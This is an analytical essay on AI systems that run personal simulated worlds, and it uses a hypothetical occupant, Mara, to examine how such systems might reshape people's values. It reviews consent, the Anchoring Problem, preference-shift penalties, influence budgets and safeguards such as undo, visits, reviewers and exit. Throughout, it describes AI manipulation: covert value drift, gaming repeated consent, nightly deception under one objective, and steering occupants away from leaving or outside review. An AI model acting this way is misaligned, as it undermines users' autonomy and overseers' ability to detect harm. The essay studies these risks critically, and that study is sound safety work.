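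In *Autonomy and adaptive preferences*, Colburn (2011) discusses a case from Marilyn Friedman that exposes the weakness. A woman was raised to want to obey her husband. She doesn't want to wash the dishes, and wishes she had no such disobedient feelings. According to Dworkin's account, she should side with her wish to be obedient. Friedman thinks her reluctance to wash the dishes may be the more autonomous part of her. Colburn adds that the higher-order wish may itself be an adaptive preference, if she formed it because her society offers so little to independent women.

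Mara's world could produce the same pattern. Her neighbours tease earnest artists, her friends admire people who know how to relax, and she comes to find ambition faintly embarrassing. When she feels drawn to the piano, she puts it down to vanity. She now approves of wanting only comedy, but her world shaped both the preference and her approval of it.

Adding another layer of reflection doesn't help, because the AI has had ten years to influence every judgement Mara could use to check its influence. If someone asks her whether she trusts her own approval, she will answer with a judgement that also developed in this town, among these neighbours. Thinking it through with her piano teacher may not help either, since chatbots instructed to stay neutral still shifted people's values in Rahman and colleagues' experiment.

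Parents, schools and friends also form our judgement before we can assess them. If this disqualified our approval, nobody could ever approve of anything, which is a good reason to doubt that influence alone makes a value inauthentic. But most people are influenced by many sources that disagree. A girl whose parents despise art may have a teacher who loves it, and she can use each to question the other. Mara's influences all come from one system, which may also gain from the answer she reaches.

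Coherence might offer a test that doesn't depend on trusting any one of Mara's judgements. Forrester considers the idea that a change of desire is rational if it removes conflicts, such as wanting a thing and also wanting not to want it. Sensible changes would then be modest steps from a person's existing desires, and entering the desire machine would be far too large a leap. He objects that an adult is hardly a more coherent version of the five-year-old she used to be. Someone with no desires at all is perfectly coherent, and Stalin's desire to send his enemies to Siberia fitted well with his other desires. Mara's case adds a further problem, because her drift consisted entirely of modest steps and losing the nagging wish to compose removed a conflict.

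Forrester's own solution is that desires, like fears and beliefs, can fit their objects well or badly. It is fitting to fear something that could harm you, and to desire something that is worth wanting. Getting something you want does you more good if it is more worth wanting. What is fitting to want can differ between individuals, so it is fitting for a dog to want dog food. Comedy is surely worth something to Mara, and on this account she might lose little by watching it, but she might lose a lot if she stopped wanting anything else.

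The best objection to Forrester's answer is that somebody has to decide what is worth wanting. Yampolskiy proposed personal worlds so that nobody would have to settle such questions for other people. Forrester accepts that his answer abandons the idea that a person's good depends only on what she happens to want, and he thinks the answer is worth that loss. An AI that adopted his answer would sometimes have to tell Mara that she was wrong about her own good, using a standard she might not share.

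### How the change came about

Colburn judges a preference by its history. In his account, autonomous people decide for themselves what is valuable and live accordingly. People don't decide for themselves when a covert influence explains their preference. An influence is covert if it would stop explaining the preference once the person knew about it, so merely not knowing about an influence doesn't make it covert.

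Colburn borrows an example from Roger Crisp, in which a cinema flashes single-frame adverts for ice cream during a film. The audience want ice cream in the interval and suppose they want it because it is delicious. If they learned about the adverts, they would either find other reasons for wanting ice cream or come to see the desire as an unwelcome craving. Similarly, the fox can't go on believing the grapes are sour once he realizes he believes it only because he can't reach them. But a Stoic who trains herself to want less can know exactly what she is doing, which is why Elster and Colburn see nothing wrong with deliberate changes of character like hers.

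This test gives plausible results for two of the Maras. The one who gave up could hardly keep calling composing pompous if she saw that she came to think so because her teachers left. The one who decided could give her reasons, and they would correctly explain her decision.

The case of the Mara who drifted is harder to judge. She can know that she loves these dramas because she has watched so many of them, and still love them, just as a harpist can know that years of practice made her love the harp. If exposure works this openly, the influence isn't covert in Colburn's sense, even if the AI planned it. But she might feel differently if she learned that the AI offered the dramas to make her easier to please. One could tell her and see whether her preference survived, but the dramas would already have shaped the person reacting to the news. Colburn claims only that freedom from covert influence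 is necessary for independence, and leaves open whether it is enough.

Agnes Callard's *Aspiration* (2018) describes how people can take part in changing their own values. Lang's *Dropping Anchor or Chasing the Horizon?* (2025) applies Callard's account to AI advisers. An aspirant tries to acquire a value that she doesn't yet fully grasp. For example, she might enrol in a music course because she suspects that she is missing something. She will fully understand that reason only if the course succeeds. She needs teachers and encouragement, but nobody can do the work for her or simply implant a love of music in her.

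This helps with the problem of the earlier and the later self, because the aspirant is already trying to acquire the values that her later self will hold. Mara was an aspirant when she struggled with harmony. She could even have aspired to comedy, if she had arrived anxious and severe and had set out to learn to enjoy an idle evening. But many changes that people welcome involve no aspiration. People fall in love without planning to, or gradually lose interest in an old ambition without noticing. So the fact that Mara wasn't trying to change isn't enough to make her drift suspect. Aspiration can be a sign that a change is a person's own, but it shouldn't be a requirement.

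Nora Ammann, writing in 2023 about AI systems that change human values, also looks at the process. She distinguishes legitimate from illegitimate value change, and connects legitimacy with people's ability to decide for themselves how they change. An AI could respect that ability while still influencing Mara a great deal, for example by arguing with her openly or introducing her to people who live differently. It would undermine that ability by exploiting a compulsion or removing anything that might have made her reconsider. The objection is that self-determination comes in degrees, and no clear line separates a well-timed suggestion from manipulation. This makes borderline cases hard to judge, but the case of the missing teachers is not borderline.

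The remaining test is whether Mara would have changed anyway. This measures how much her world influenced her, which is different from whether the change is her own. It seems unfair to blame her world if ten years of office work would also have ended her composing, but a hypnotist who makes a woman resign from her job has interfered with her even if she was about to resign. Conversely, if Mara's world introduces her to a kind of counterpoint that nobody in her old town had heard of, her love of it may be entirely her own. The ordinary life used for the comparison may not have been free either. Exhaustion and a discouraging teacher might have ended her composing without her ever deciding to stop.

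### Consent at each step

An AI that needed Mara's permission to change her would at least not do so without her knowledge. Alongside the experience machine in *Anarchy, State, and Utopia*, Nozick imagines a transformation machine that turns people into whatever sort of person they would like to be. He notes that some people would refuse to use it because it seems like cheating. He then asks whether they would deserve what it gave them any less than what they already owe to their genes and early childhood.

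The strongest case for consent is a single, clear request. Suppose Mara arrives tormented by perfectionism and asks the AI to make her care less about her mistakes. Colburn allows that a person who has failed to change by her own efforts might openly decide to put herself in the hands of an expert in covert techniques. She would know she had chosen the technique even though it was hidden from her. If Mara became more easy-going in this way, the change would be hers in a sense that the drift was not. Callard's account suggests a limit. If a machine installed a love of counterpoint in Mara, she would miss the work through which people come to understand what they love.

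Consent becomes less reliable when the AI asks for it repeatedly. Suppose Mara composes on six evenings a week when she arrives. At any point she would agree to give up one more evening, but she would refuse to give up two at once. If the AI asks her once a year to give up one more, she will agree each time, and after six requests she will no longer compose at all.

| Year | Evenings of composing before | What the AI proposes | What that year's Mara says | What the Mara who entered would say |
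|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6 | 5 | Yes | Yes |
| 2 | 5 | 4 | Yes | No |
| 3 | 4 | 3 | Yes | No |
| 4 | 3 | 2 | Yes | No |
| 5 | 2 | 1 | Yes | No |
| 6 | 1 | 0 | Yes | No |

Mara agrees to six small changes, each of which the AI describes truthfully, and ends up agreeing to something she would have refused outright at the start. Requiring the consent of every earlier version of Mara would prevent this, but it would also keep her at five evenings for life, even if she later found good reasons to stop. The AI could instead remind her each year that she started at six. This would help by showing her the trend, but she would judge it as someone who already thought three evenings were plenty.

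In *Friendship Is Optimal*, a story that a writer known as Iceman published online in 2012, an AI runs a virtual world of cartoon ponies and follows a similar rule. It may alter a person's mind only with that person's consent. The AI obeys the rule, but it is a brilliant persuader and chooses when to ask and what to mention. A story isn't evidence, but this one shows why such a rule gives an AI a reason to become good at getting permission. Williams and colleagues found that real chatbots had learned to single out the users who would reward bad advice.

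Blanket consent at entry would avoid the repeated questions, but Mara could hardly know what she was agreeing to. Lang concedes that even for a personalized adviser, it could be very hard to predict how the system would behave with a given user or influence her. He also argues that nobody can coherently use personalization to submit to an AI that disregards her perspective, and compares this to Mill's argument against selling oneself into slavery. The right to withdraw consent helps only if Mara might still want to use it, and the change she agreed to may have removed that wish.

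Requiring consent therefore rules out some serious wrongs, such as secret surgery, and it works best for a specific change that Mara herself requests. But it doesn't remove the circularity, because an influence that changes what she approves of can also change what she agrees to.

### The Anchoring Problem

An AI that talks with Mara every day has to decide whether to believe her when she expresses different values, even though philosophers haven't settled these questions. Lang calls this the Anchoring Problem. A personal adviser can "chase the horizon" by adjusting to its user's current values or aspirations, or "drop anchor" by holding to the values the user started with.

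Lang imagines an adviser that keeps two models of its user, one of the person she is and one of the person she wants to be. Its advice aims to bring the first closer to the second. Suppose that a friend asks Mara to write a song for his wedding, and her adviser encourages her because she wants to be a composer. She replies that this isn't who she is. There are three possible explanations:

- The adviser's models were wrong, and composing never mattered to her as much as it thought.
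- The models were right, but her values have changed.
- The models are still right, and she is making excuses because composing is hard.

If Mara says she never cared about composing, that suggests a mistake in the models, while saying she no longer cares suggests a change in her values. But someone making excuses could say either and believe it. Lang is especially wary of the step from "I find this too hard" to "this asks too much of anyone", because living up to one's values often feels too hard at the time.

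An adviser that always held people to their existing values would treat every real change as weakness, and one that always followed their latest desires would indulge every passing mood. Giving extra weight to a person's considered values is a reasonable default, but it can also go wrong. Huckleberry Finn believes that helping Jim escape from slavery is wrong, but he helps him anyway and feels guilty about it. An adviser that held Huck to his considered values would have told him to turn Jim in.

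Lang proposes that the adviser and the user reason together. The adviser asks Mara what she felt when it suggested the song, what has changed, and whether she has found composing too hard before and kept going. She has to justify only the claim that her values have changed, not the new values themselves. The more abrupt, important and unexplained the change, the more explanation the adviser may ask for, but it cannot overrule her. Feeling that she has betrayed herself would suggest that she is making excuses, while feeling that composing is now somebody else's ambition would suggest a real change. When the evidence is unclear, the adviser leaves its models as they are and waits.

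This procedure is sensible for an adviser on a phone, but a personal world weakens several conditions it depends on. Asking for more explanation when a change is abrupt does little about slow drift. Lang acknowledges that values can shift so gradually that people don't notice until something alerts them, and in a personal world, the AI can keep out whatever would have alerted them.

He trusts the user's testimony partly because the adviser can't see the life around her. Mara's AI sees nearly all of the life around Mara, because it arranges it. It would still learn from her testimony how things feel to her, but it would learn much less about events it hadn't seen.

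Lang also discusses the risk that an adviser will change the values it is trying to describe. A user who thinks the adviser knows her better than she knows herself may accept a false description and then grow into it. He considers people more vulnerable if they consult the adviser constantly or are socially isolated, and less vulnerable if they belong to communities that can counterbalance it. He proposes that advisers by default use only text and state facts with as little bias as they can. He adds that advertisers, politicians and relatives already influence people all the time, often with less consent. Mara consults her AI constantly, through people she takes for friends, and has no community that it doesn't run, so she is highly vulnerable by his criteria.

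The adviser's method for vetting changes also can't be open to revision in the same way as the user's other values. If Mara persuaded the adviser to adopt a new method, it would have approved the new method using the old one, then discarded the old method on which that approval rested. Lang concludes that an adviser can't be neutral about how values change. Someone has to give it a theory of how growth differs from weakness before anyone uses it. A personal world that promised to follow only its occupant's values would also need such a theory, and the occupant would not have chosen it.

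### Reasons not to mind drift

All of this assumes that people should guard against losing their values. The usual reason, as in the astronaut example, is that people seldom get what they have stopped wanting. But this matters most to those who must secure things for themselves. If an AI keeps Mara safe and fed no matter what she cares about, she risks much less by changing. The AI needs stable values because everyone depends on it, but the people it looks after may not need them. Few sixty-year-olds wish they still had all the values they held at twenty, and people in the AI's care might likewise decide, after long thought, that they would rather keep changing.

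On this view, there was nothing wrong with Mara's drift as such. One objection is that enough drift could take people anywhere, including into cruelty or madness. In response, an AI could set broad limits on how people change and leave them free within those limits. This would allow much more change than any of the tests, but somebody would still have to choose the limits. If the AI based them on what people approve of today, it would free individuals from their own past values but hold everyone to the values of one generation.

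Other people think that a person's real values are largely inborn and hardly change, and that people instead change the values they profess, often because doing so wins approval. On this view, someone's professed values can drift away from her real ones without her noticing. If Mara has a deep need to make things and have others hear them, ten years as a spectator have been bad for her, whatever she now says. A loyal AI would then have something fixed to serve even as her opinions changed.

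The same theory can support the opposite conclusion. Perhaps Mara never loved composing and only wanted the admiration it could win her in her old town. Once she had nobody to impress, she went back to what she had always liked. Her choices fit both explanations, so deciding between them requires other evidence, such as what she returns to when nobody is watching and nothing else is on offer. An AI that ran her world could arrange that test, but its control over her life for the previous ten years could have influenced the result.

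## Designs that limit the world's influence on its occupant

Designers could limit how much a world changes Mara without first deciding which changes are her own. They could penalize the AI for changing her, cap the total change, or give her and other people ways to interrupt it. Most of the technical proposals compare her with the person she would have been without the AI.

### Forecasting a shift and penalizing it

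*Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems* (Carroll, Dragan and colleagues, 2022) proposes that, before releasing a recommender, developers check how it would change people's preferences.

Developers start by forecasting how a new recommender would affect users. They train a neural network on records of what earlier recommenders offered and what users chose, so that it can estimate each user's preferences at every step. Since nobody can observe preferences directly, the training rewards estimates that predict the user's next choice, which requires an assumption about how preferences lead to choices. To make the forecast, the new recommender makes an offer to a simulated user, and the network predicts her choice. The developers add that choice to her history and repeat the process.

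The developers then name some "safe shifts", meaning changes they trust not to be especially harmful. The paper uses two. One is no change at all, and the other is whatever change would happen if the recommender chose its offers at random, which the paper calls a natural preference shift. Ideally, a "natural" shift would be one that happened when a user had access to all content and full control over how her preferences developed, and random offers are a practical substitute for those conditions.

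Finally, the developers change what the recommender maximizes. In the experiments, three versions of the user rate whatever she picks, and their ratings count equally:

score = rating by her current self + rating by her initial self + rating by her natural self

Suppose Mara now rates an evening of comedy 9, but rated it 4 on arrival and would still rate it 4 if her offers had been random. Those ratings add up to a score of 17. An evening of composing, which all three versions of her rate 6, scores 18. If her world kept her composing but taught her to despise gardening, the score would not change, because it covers only what she does and she never gardens.

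The researchers tested the method on simulated users whose tastes were directions on a circle. The users all started near the same direction and tended to adopt tastes that seemed likely to be easier to satisfy. In two regions of the circle, users chose more predictably, so a recommender could earn more engagement by moving them there. A recommender trained with reinforcement learning moved the users into one of these regions. A myopic recommender had the same but weaker effect. With random offers, tastes stayed more spread out and drifted the other way.

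The table gives the total ratings that users' choices received, averaged over 1,000 simulated runs. The first column of figures is what the paper calls engagement.

| Recommender | Current self | Initial self | Natural self | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Myopic | 5.71 | 1.99 | 2.01 | 9.69 |
| Reinforcement learning | 7.49 | −0.08 | −1.09 | 6.33 |
| Myopic, with penalty | 6.20 | 3.61 | 3.10 | 12.90 |
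| Reinforcement learning, with penalty | 5.28 | 6.21 | 4.57 | 16.05 |

Without the penalty, reinforcement learning gave users things they had come to value highly but would not have valued at all at the start. The penalty reversed this and reduced engagement by 30%. The paper calls that loss slight, but a company whose revenue depends on engagement might disagree.

The sum was both the training target and the test, so its rise shows that the training worked but doesn't show that the remaining shifts were good. The researchers also chose a setting in which reinforcement learning's incentive to change people would lead it to do so. The simulation therefore doesn't show how often real recommenders do this, or whether the method would work on real users.

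These figures also depended on knowing exactly how the simulated users changed. When the recommenders trained on the network's forecasts instead, the penalty still worked, raising the initial selves' score from −1.24 to 5.61. But the forecasts overrated the worst system, unpenalized reinforcement learning, giving it a sum of 8.91 when its true sum was 6.33. They still ranked it below the penalized version, which is enough for choosing between two recommenders. An AI that forecast Mara's next thirty years would have far more room for error. Carroll and colleagues add that their "preferences" are whatever drives a user's immediate behaviour, so the method doesn't capture long-term preferences, let alone values.

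### Objectives that refer to a life without the AI

Carroll and colleagues (2024) express similar ideas in the dynamic-reward model, in which a person's ratings change as she does. They define the natural evolution of her preferences as the course those preferences would take if the AI always did nothing. An AI influences her if it makes any other course more or less likely.

Under the natural-shifts objective, the AI judges each day by the ratings of the person she would have been that day if it had done nothing. When several outcomes are possible, it weights their ratings by probability:

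score for day *t* = Σ P(θ on day *t* if the AI does nothing) × R_θ(day *t*)

If Mara would have discovered the cello on her own in her third year, her love of it counts from then on, so the AI has no reason to hide cellos from her. But the AI gets no credit for helping her change in ways she wouldn't have changed without it.

It may also push her away from her natural course. The would-be poet Derek would keep his ambition if left alone, so this objective would push him into a life he hates. The false promises about tonight's episode cause a similar problem. A Mara who had never been tricked would believe the promise and rate the evening 8, so the AI would trick the actual Mara every night, however cheated she felt.

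Farquhar and colleagues' path-specific objectives (2022) are meant to remove the AI's incentive to change Mara's tastes. An evening of comedy can raise the AI's score along two paths. Mara enjoys the evening, and it also makes her fonder of comedy, which raises her later ratings. The AI plans as if only the first path existed, so changing her tastes adds nothing to the score it predicts. It must still assume some tastes when it scores later evenings, and it can use those she would have had without the AI. For this reason, Carroll and colleagues list the approach alongside the natural-shifts objective. Mara's tastes can still change when the incentive is gone. In Dean and Morgenstern's model, an AI that never planned beyond tonight also lacked the incentive, and her second taste still faded.

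Under the constrained objective, the AI maximizes Mara's ratings as she gives them, but it may use only policies that leave every possible course of her preferences exactly as likely as it would be without the AI. This rules out Bob's conspiracy theories, but also the nudge that gets Diana exercising. Mara would lose her piano teacher too, since good lessons change what a pupil likes. In most of the paper's examples, the best remaining policy is to do nothing.

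A policy is "unambiguously desirable" if every version of the person that the AI could bring about would rate it at least as highly as doing nothing. Among these policies, the AI looks for one that it can't improve for any version without making it worse for another. The AI may therefore influence the person, as long as none of these versions would rate its policy below doing nothing.

Doing nothing always passes this test. For Bob and Diana it is the only policy that passes, because one of their two selves objects to any other. Each additional self adds another veto, so an AI that could turn Mara into a thousand different people would have to satisfy all of them, including any fanatics.

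The rule can also allow more than its name suggests. Suppose that without the AI, Mara would spend thirty days at a dull job, which both her entry self and her changed self rate 5 a day. The AI could instead give her fifteen days of composing and fifteen of entertainment. Her entry self rates this plan 150, the same as the job, and her changed self rates it 225. The plan passes, even though it contains enough entertainment to change her permanently. Thirty days of composing would have been worth 180 to her entry self, but the AI gives up that entire 30-point gain over the job to please her changed self.

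### A budget for influence

*Constructive Alignment* would allow influence but ration it. Its rule of "bounded influence" measures how far the AI has moved a person from where a baseline policy would have left her:

Δ(*t*) = *d*(average θ at time *t* with the AI, average θ at time *t* with the baseline)

Here *d* is a measure of distance. If θ is a list of tastes, *d* could be the straight-line distance between two lists. If tastes are hard to observe, it could measure how differently the two Maras would choose in the same situation. The rule sets two limits, δ and *B*:

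Δ(*t*) ≤ δ at every step, and Σ Δ(*t*) ≤ *B* over the whole period

Suppose the AI tracks the share of evenings that Mara wants to spend composing. The baseline is 60% and her world has brought her to 50%, so Δ is 0.1. Each day there uses 0.1 of the budget, or 36.5 in a year. Two weeks at a distance of 0.5 uses only 7. Over a long life, a fixed budget would therefore rule out almost any lasting influence, even a small one, while still allowing a drastic but brief one.

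The limit δ might prevent the drastic change. *Constructive Alignment* presents δ as a limit on speed, but the formula limits how far Mara may be from the baseline at any moment, so she could move the entire permitted distance overnight.

Averages can also hide an influence. Suppose the AI randomly turns Mara into a full-time composer with 60% probability and a full-time spectator otherwise. On average, she spends 60% of her evenings composing, as in the baseline, so Δ is zero even though her life changes completely either way. The constrained objective would detect this influence because it compares the probabilities of all outcomes, not only their average.

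A budget treats good and bad influence the same. A teacher who inspires Mara and a flatterer who spoils her use up the same amount of the budget if they change her equally. *Constructive Alignment* therefore adds further rules. One forbids the AI to increase the factual errors behind a person's preferences, which would stop Bob's AI. Another requires that the person have little regret when she looks back at the end on the whole course of events, but by then the AI will have had years to influence her judgment.

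Under the proposal, designers choose the baseline and the size of the budget. One suggested baseline for an AI that teaches is a human tutor, in which case ordinary learning would use none of the budget.

### Keeping the AI's picture of the occupant current

An AI can also hold Mara in place by relying on an old picture of her. Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero (2026), in *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms*, study this with a mathematical model of people who use personal AI assistants. Leaving out random exploration and the influence of friends, each step works as follows:

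- The AI moves its picture of the user a fraction λ of the way towards her current values.
- The user moves a fraction α of the way towards the AI's picture, because she relies on an assistant built around it.
- She also moves a fraction *w* of the way towards the values that suit her surroundings, which keep changing.

If the surroundings change at a steady speed, she ends up (α + λ)/(λ*w*) steps behind them with the AI and 1/*w* steps behind without it. With the paper's usual values of 0.1 for α and 0.05 for *w*, she is 20 steps behind without the AI, 220 with an AI that updates very slowly (λ = 0.01), and 22 with one that updates quickly (λ = 0.9). In this model, fast updating therefore removes nearly all the entrenchment that the AI causes.

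People may not notice the problem by themselves. In the model, they use the assistant as long as its picture resembles them, so a user will keep using an AI when both have fallen behind together. Tomašev and colleagues call this a trust trap and add that a flattering AI makes it harder to escape. They also warn that rapid updating may be hard to put into practice and may make real systems swing back and forth.

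In their model, the surroundings change independently and pull the user forward, but Mara's surroundings come from the AI. If they match the AI's picture of her, she moves towards that picture while it moves towards her, and they meet in between. If a passing whim shifts her values, the fraction of the shift that remains after they meet is λ/(λ + α + *w*). The table compares the two situations.

| Speed of updating (λ) | Steps behind independent surroundings | Share of a whim that lasts when the AI sets the surroundings |
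|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 220 | 6% |
| 0.1 | 40 | 40% |
| 0.9 | 22 | 86% |

Fast updating prevents entrenchment when something outside the AI keeps its user in touch with a changing world. But when the AI supplies Mara's world, fast updating speeds up the drift in her values, because the AI rebuilds her life around each mood before the mood can pass. An AI that updates slowly would pull her back towards the person she used to be, even if she had good reasons to change.

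Adapting at a speed that depends on the kind of change would work better. The AI could adapt to her new favourite soup at once but wait a year before concluding that she no longer cares about music. It would then have to distinguish a mood from a change of values, which Lang's adviser struggles to do.

Tomašev and colleagues also describe an AI that loosens its hold and updates faster when the user's values no longer suit her surroundings. In simulation, this let users recover from a sudden change that trapped them when the setting was fixed. But the AI can notice the mismatch only in surroundings it didn't design.

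### What "without the system" means in a personal world

Most of these designs depend on an estimate of how Mara would have developed without the AI. The idea is clear enough for a recommender, since she would see a random or chronological feed and the rest of her life would continue. But a personal world makes up her whole life, so there is nothing outside it to continue. Carroll and colleagues assume that the AI can take an action that amounts to doing nothing, though they grant that such an action can be hard to define. They advise more caution about influence in the cases where defining it is hardest.

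If the AI did nothing at all, the street, the piano and the neighbours would disappear. Every possible Mara would prefer nearly any life to that empty void, including one spent on the sofa. The test of unambiguous desirability seemed too strict because it often permits only inaction, but with the void as its baseline it would permit nearly any life, which would make it almost worthless.

The AI could instead keep the world running but stop adapting it, which would isolate the effect of further tailoring. If it stopped in Mara's tenth year, the world would still contain ten years of the AI's choices. Even if it stopped on her first day, the world would contain its first guesses about her.

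Random offers are harder to define for a personal world than for a recommender, which can draw from a list of existing videos. Nobody has a list of everything that could happen to Mara, so somebody would have to write one, and its proportions would affect what counts as natural. Suppose the list contains only composing and entertainment, in equal parts. Mara comes to rate entertainment 9 after ten days of it, which would take about twenty days in the random world. From then on, her new taste would count as natural under Carroll and colleagues' 2022 penalty. Sixty days of entertainment would score 1,170, compared with 1,080 for sixty days of composing.

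If the baseline is instead her old town, where her tastes would have stayed as they were, entertainment would score 970 and the AI would do better to keep her composing. Under this penalty, the designers' choice of baseline therefore determines whether entertainment or composing scores higher.

The old town comes closest to what people ordinarily mean by "without the system", but nobody can observe how Mara would have lived had she stayed there. Operators could admit applicants by lottery and compare them with the people still waiting, which would give a fair estimate of the average effect over the first few years. The comparison would show little about Mara in particular, and it would stop working once most of the people on the waiting list had entered worlds of their own.

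An ordinary life is not always a good standard either. *Constructive Alignment* acknowledges that a no-intervention baseline helps limit manipulation but fails people who were already heading towards addiction or violence.

The 2022 paper's ideal is a user with access to everything and full control over her own development. Using her as the baseline would avoid relying on the accidental features of any particular town. But this is close to extrapolated volition, because the AI would have to work out who such a person would become before it could measure how far it had pushed the real user.

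A baseline can still help operators decide when to investigate. Carroll and colleagues treat a large departure from safe shifts as a reason to investigate, not as proof of harm. Operators could compare Mara with several baselines and investigate if she had moved far from all of them. But if her world had kept her from changing, she would still be close to how she was when she entered, and this check might miss the problem.

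### Undo, visits, reviewers and exit

Yampolskiy briefly suggests several safeguards that don't need a formula. One is an "undo button" for experiences that an occupant regrets. It suits sudden changes: if Mara tries a drug and wakes up craving it, she can go back to the day before. It is useless against slow drift, because no single evening caused it, and against any change she has come to like.

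The button's effect also depends on what it restores. If it resets only the world, Mara keeps the craving. An occupant who is software could return to an earlier state of memory, but she would then forget what went wrong, while the AI might remember. The AI could then try slightly different versions of the same evening until it found one she didn't regret. To prevent this, designers would have to reset the AI as well or let Mara leave herself a note. The AI could also discourage her from pressing the button by surrounding her with friends who assure her that everything turned out for the best.

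Yampolskiy mentions that operators could copy a software person at different points in her life and let each copy live in its own simulation. He presents this as a way to multiply experiences, but a copy could also help assess how a world has changed its occupant. Operators could wake a copy of Mara from the day she arrived, show her how the present Mara lives, and ask what she thinks. The world would not have influenced this copy, so she could notice gradual changes that the present Mara had not felt. Hearing her opinion would not entrench her values the way giving her a veto would. The serious objection is that the copy would presumably also be a person, with a claim to a life of her own.

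Visits to other people's worlds mainly counter narrowing and entrenchment, since Mara would encounter things that her own AI had never offered. Yampolskiy suggests that occupants rate their worlds again after trying others, but this comparison is biased towards an occupant's own world. Mara's world fits her as she is now better than Ben's does, so she would probably prefer it even if it had changed her for the worse.

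Mara's AI could discourage travel without forbidding it by proposing trips when she was tired, starting with the worlds she was least likely to enjoy, and arranging for a friend's birthday to fall on the same day. Operators could prevent much of this by fixing the dates in advance and drawing the destinations by lot. But if one model ran all the worlds, visits would do little to reveal that it was making their occupants more alike. Mara would notice that Ben's roses were new to her, but she would mistake the habits that all the occupants had picked up in their worlds for human nature.

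Outside reviewers who saw many worlds could more easily notice homogenization. With records from Mara's first year, they could also notice drift and entrenchment. Yampolskiy suggests peer review by conscious beings inside and outside an occupant's world. Insiders would know her daily life, but the same AI would have influenced them. He also suggests that an occupant watch a recording of her life and rate it from outside. Mara might be dismayed to see herself start a fourth hour of drama, but she would still judge the recording with tastes shaped by her world.

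Outside reviewers have their own tastes, and one who admires composers may mistake Mara's retirement for decline. They would also rely on the AI for their records, unless they could choose which days to inspect and talk to her alone. Mara could reasonably refuse to let strangers study her life because she wants privacy, but her AI could encourage this by filling her town with stories about snooping officials.

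Yampolskiy advises against evolutionary competition between worlds because it could set superintelligent AIs against one another. Avoiding such competition could also limit drift in occupants' values. Suppose two designs start with equal numbers of occupants, and one loses 10% of its remaining occupants each year while the other loses 2%. After twenty years, the first has kept about 12% of its occupants and the second about 67%. Operators who copied the second design would spread whatever made people stay, whether they were happy or could not imagine leaving.

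A ban on competition guards against the drift and homogenization that selection would produce, whether or not occupants choose to use it. But operators could accidentally restart the competition by copying settings from the highest-rated worlds. The ban would also give operators less reason to improve their worlds, since they wouldn't have to attract people as communities do in Nozick's framework.

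A right to leave protects occupants against changes they mind. If Mara's world bores or frightens her, she can leave, and the operators can take her departure as a sign that something is wrong. The right doesn't help if she approves of how her values have changed, or if her values have become entrenched and she experiences this as contentment.

Yampolskiy's "divorce" option is only for people who share a world, and he does not describe how an occupant would return to ordinary life. He would probably prefer that occupants forget they live in a simulation, but an occupant who had forgotten could not ask to leave, and could hardly request an undo or a visit either.

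Even if Mara knew about the exit and no one kept her from using it, she could stop wanting to leave. Her skills would suit a world that adjusts to her. After years among patient characters, she might find other people tiring, and her closest friends might exist only inside. A right to leave would therefore have to include somewhere to live, some money, and people outside who still knew her.

Designers could also make leaving the default, so that Mara spent a month outside every year unless she and an outsider agreed to skip it. Her AI could then no longer keep her inside just by letting her wish to leave fade. Observers could see which of her habits survived without the AI, although a month away, like switching off X's algorithm, would not return her to her baseline. The obvious objection is that this forces a contented adult out of her home. She could agree to the rule on arrival, but she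 might later have good reasons to resent a promise her earlier self made for her.

Contact with people who disagree could counter narrowing and entrenchment without taking the occupant out of her world. *Beyond Serendipity* (Moribe and Ushiama, 2026) tested a small version of this with music. Fourteen people each chatted with three AI agents and built a shared playlist with each. One agent's tastes were similar to the participant's, another's were mostly different, and the third had no stated tastes and tended to go along with the participant's.

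Participants reported that the agent with nearby tastes expanded their interests more than the accommodating one did (average ratings of 5.21 and 4.43). The agent with distant tastes averaged 4.64, which was not significantly different from the accommodating agent's rating. Ratings varied widely between individuals, and one person gave the distant agent 7 and the accommodating one 1. The study was small, its main result only just reached significance on a one-sided test, and it measured whether people felt their interests had grown, not what they listened to afterwards. Still, several participants missed disagreement and complained that the accommodating agent never pushed back.

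Moribe and Ushiama suggest letting users decide how far an agent's tastes should differ from their own. In a personal world, the occupant could gradually reduce that difference because agreement is more comfortable. The AI would also write both sides of every argument, so it could portray the one neighbour who still praises composing as a bore, or have him lose every debate. Mara would then come away more confident in her own view than before.

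What real people said to Mara would be harder for the AI to control, whether they were occupants of other worlds or relatives outside, provided that it could not edit their words. But she could stop answering them, and the AI could bring that about just by making sure that a more pleasant conversation was always available.
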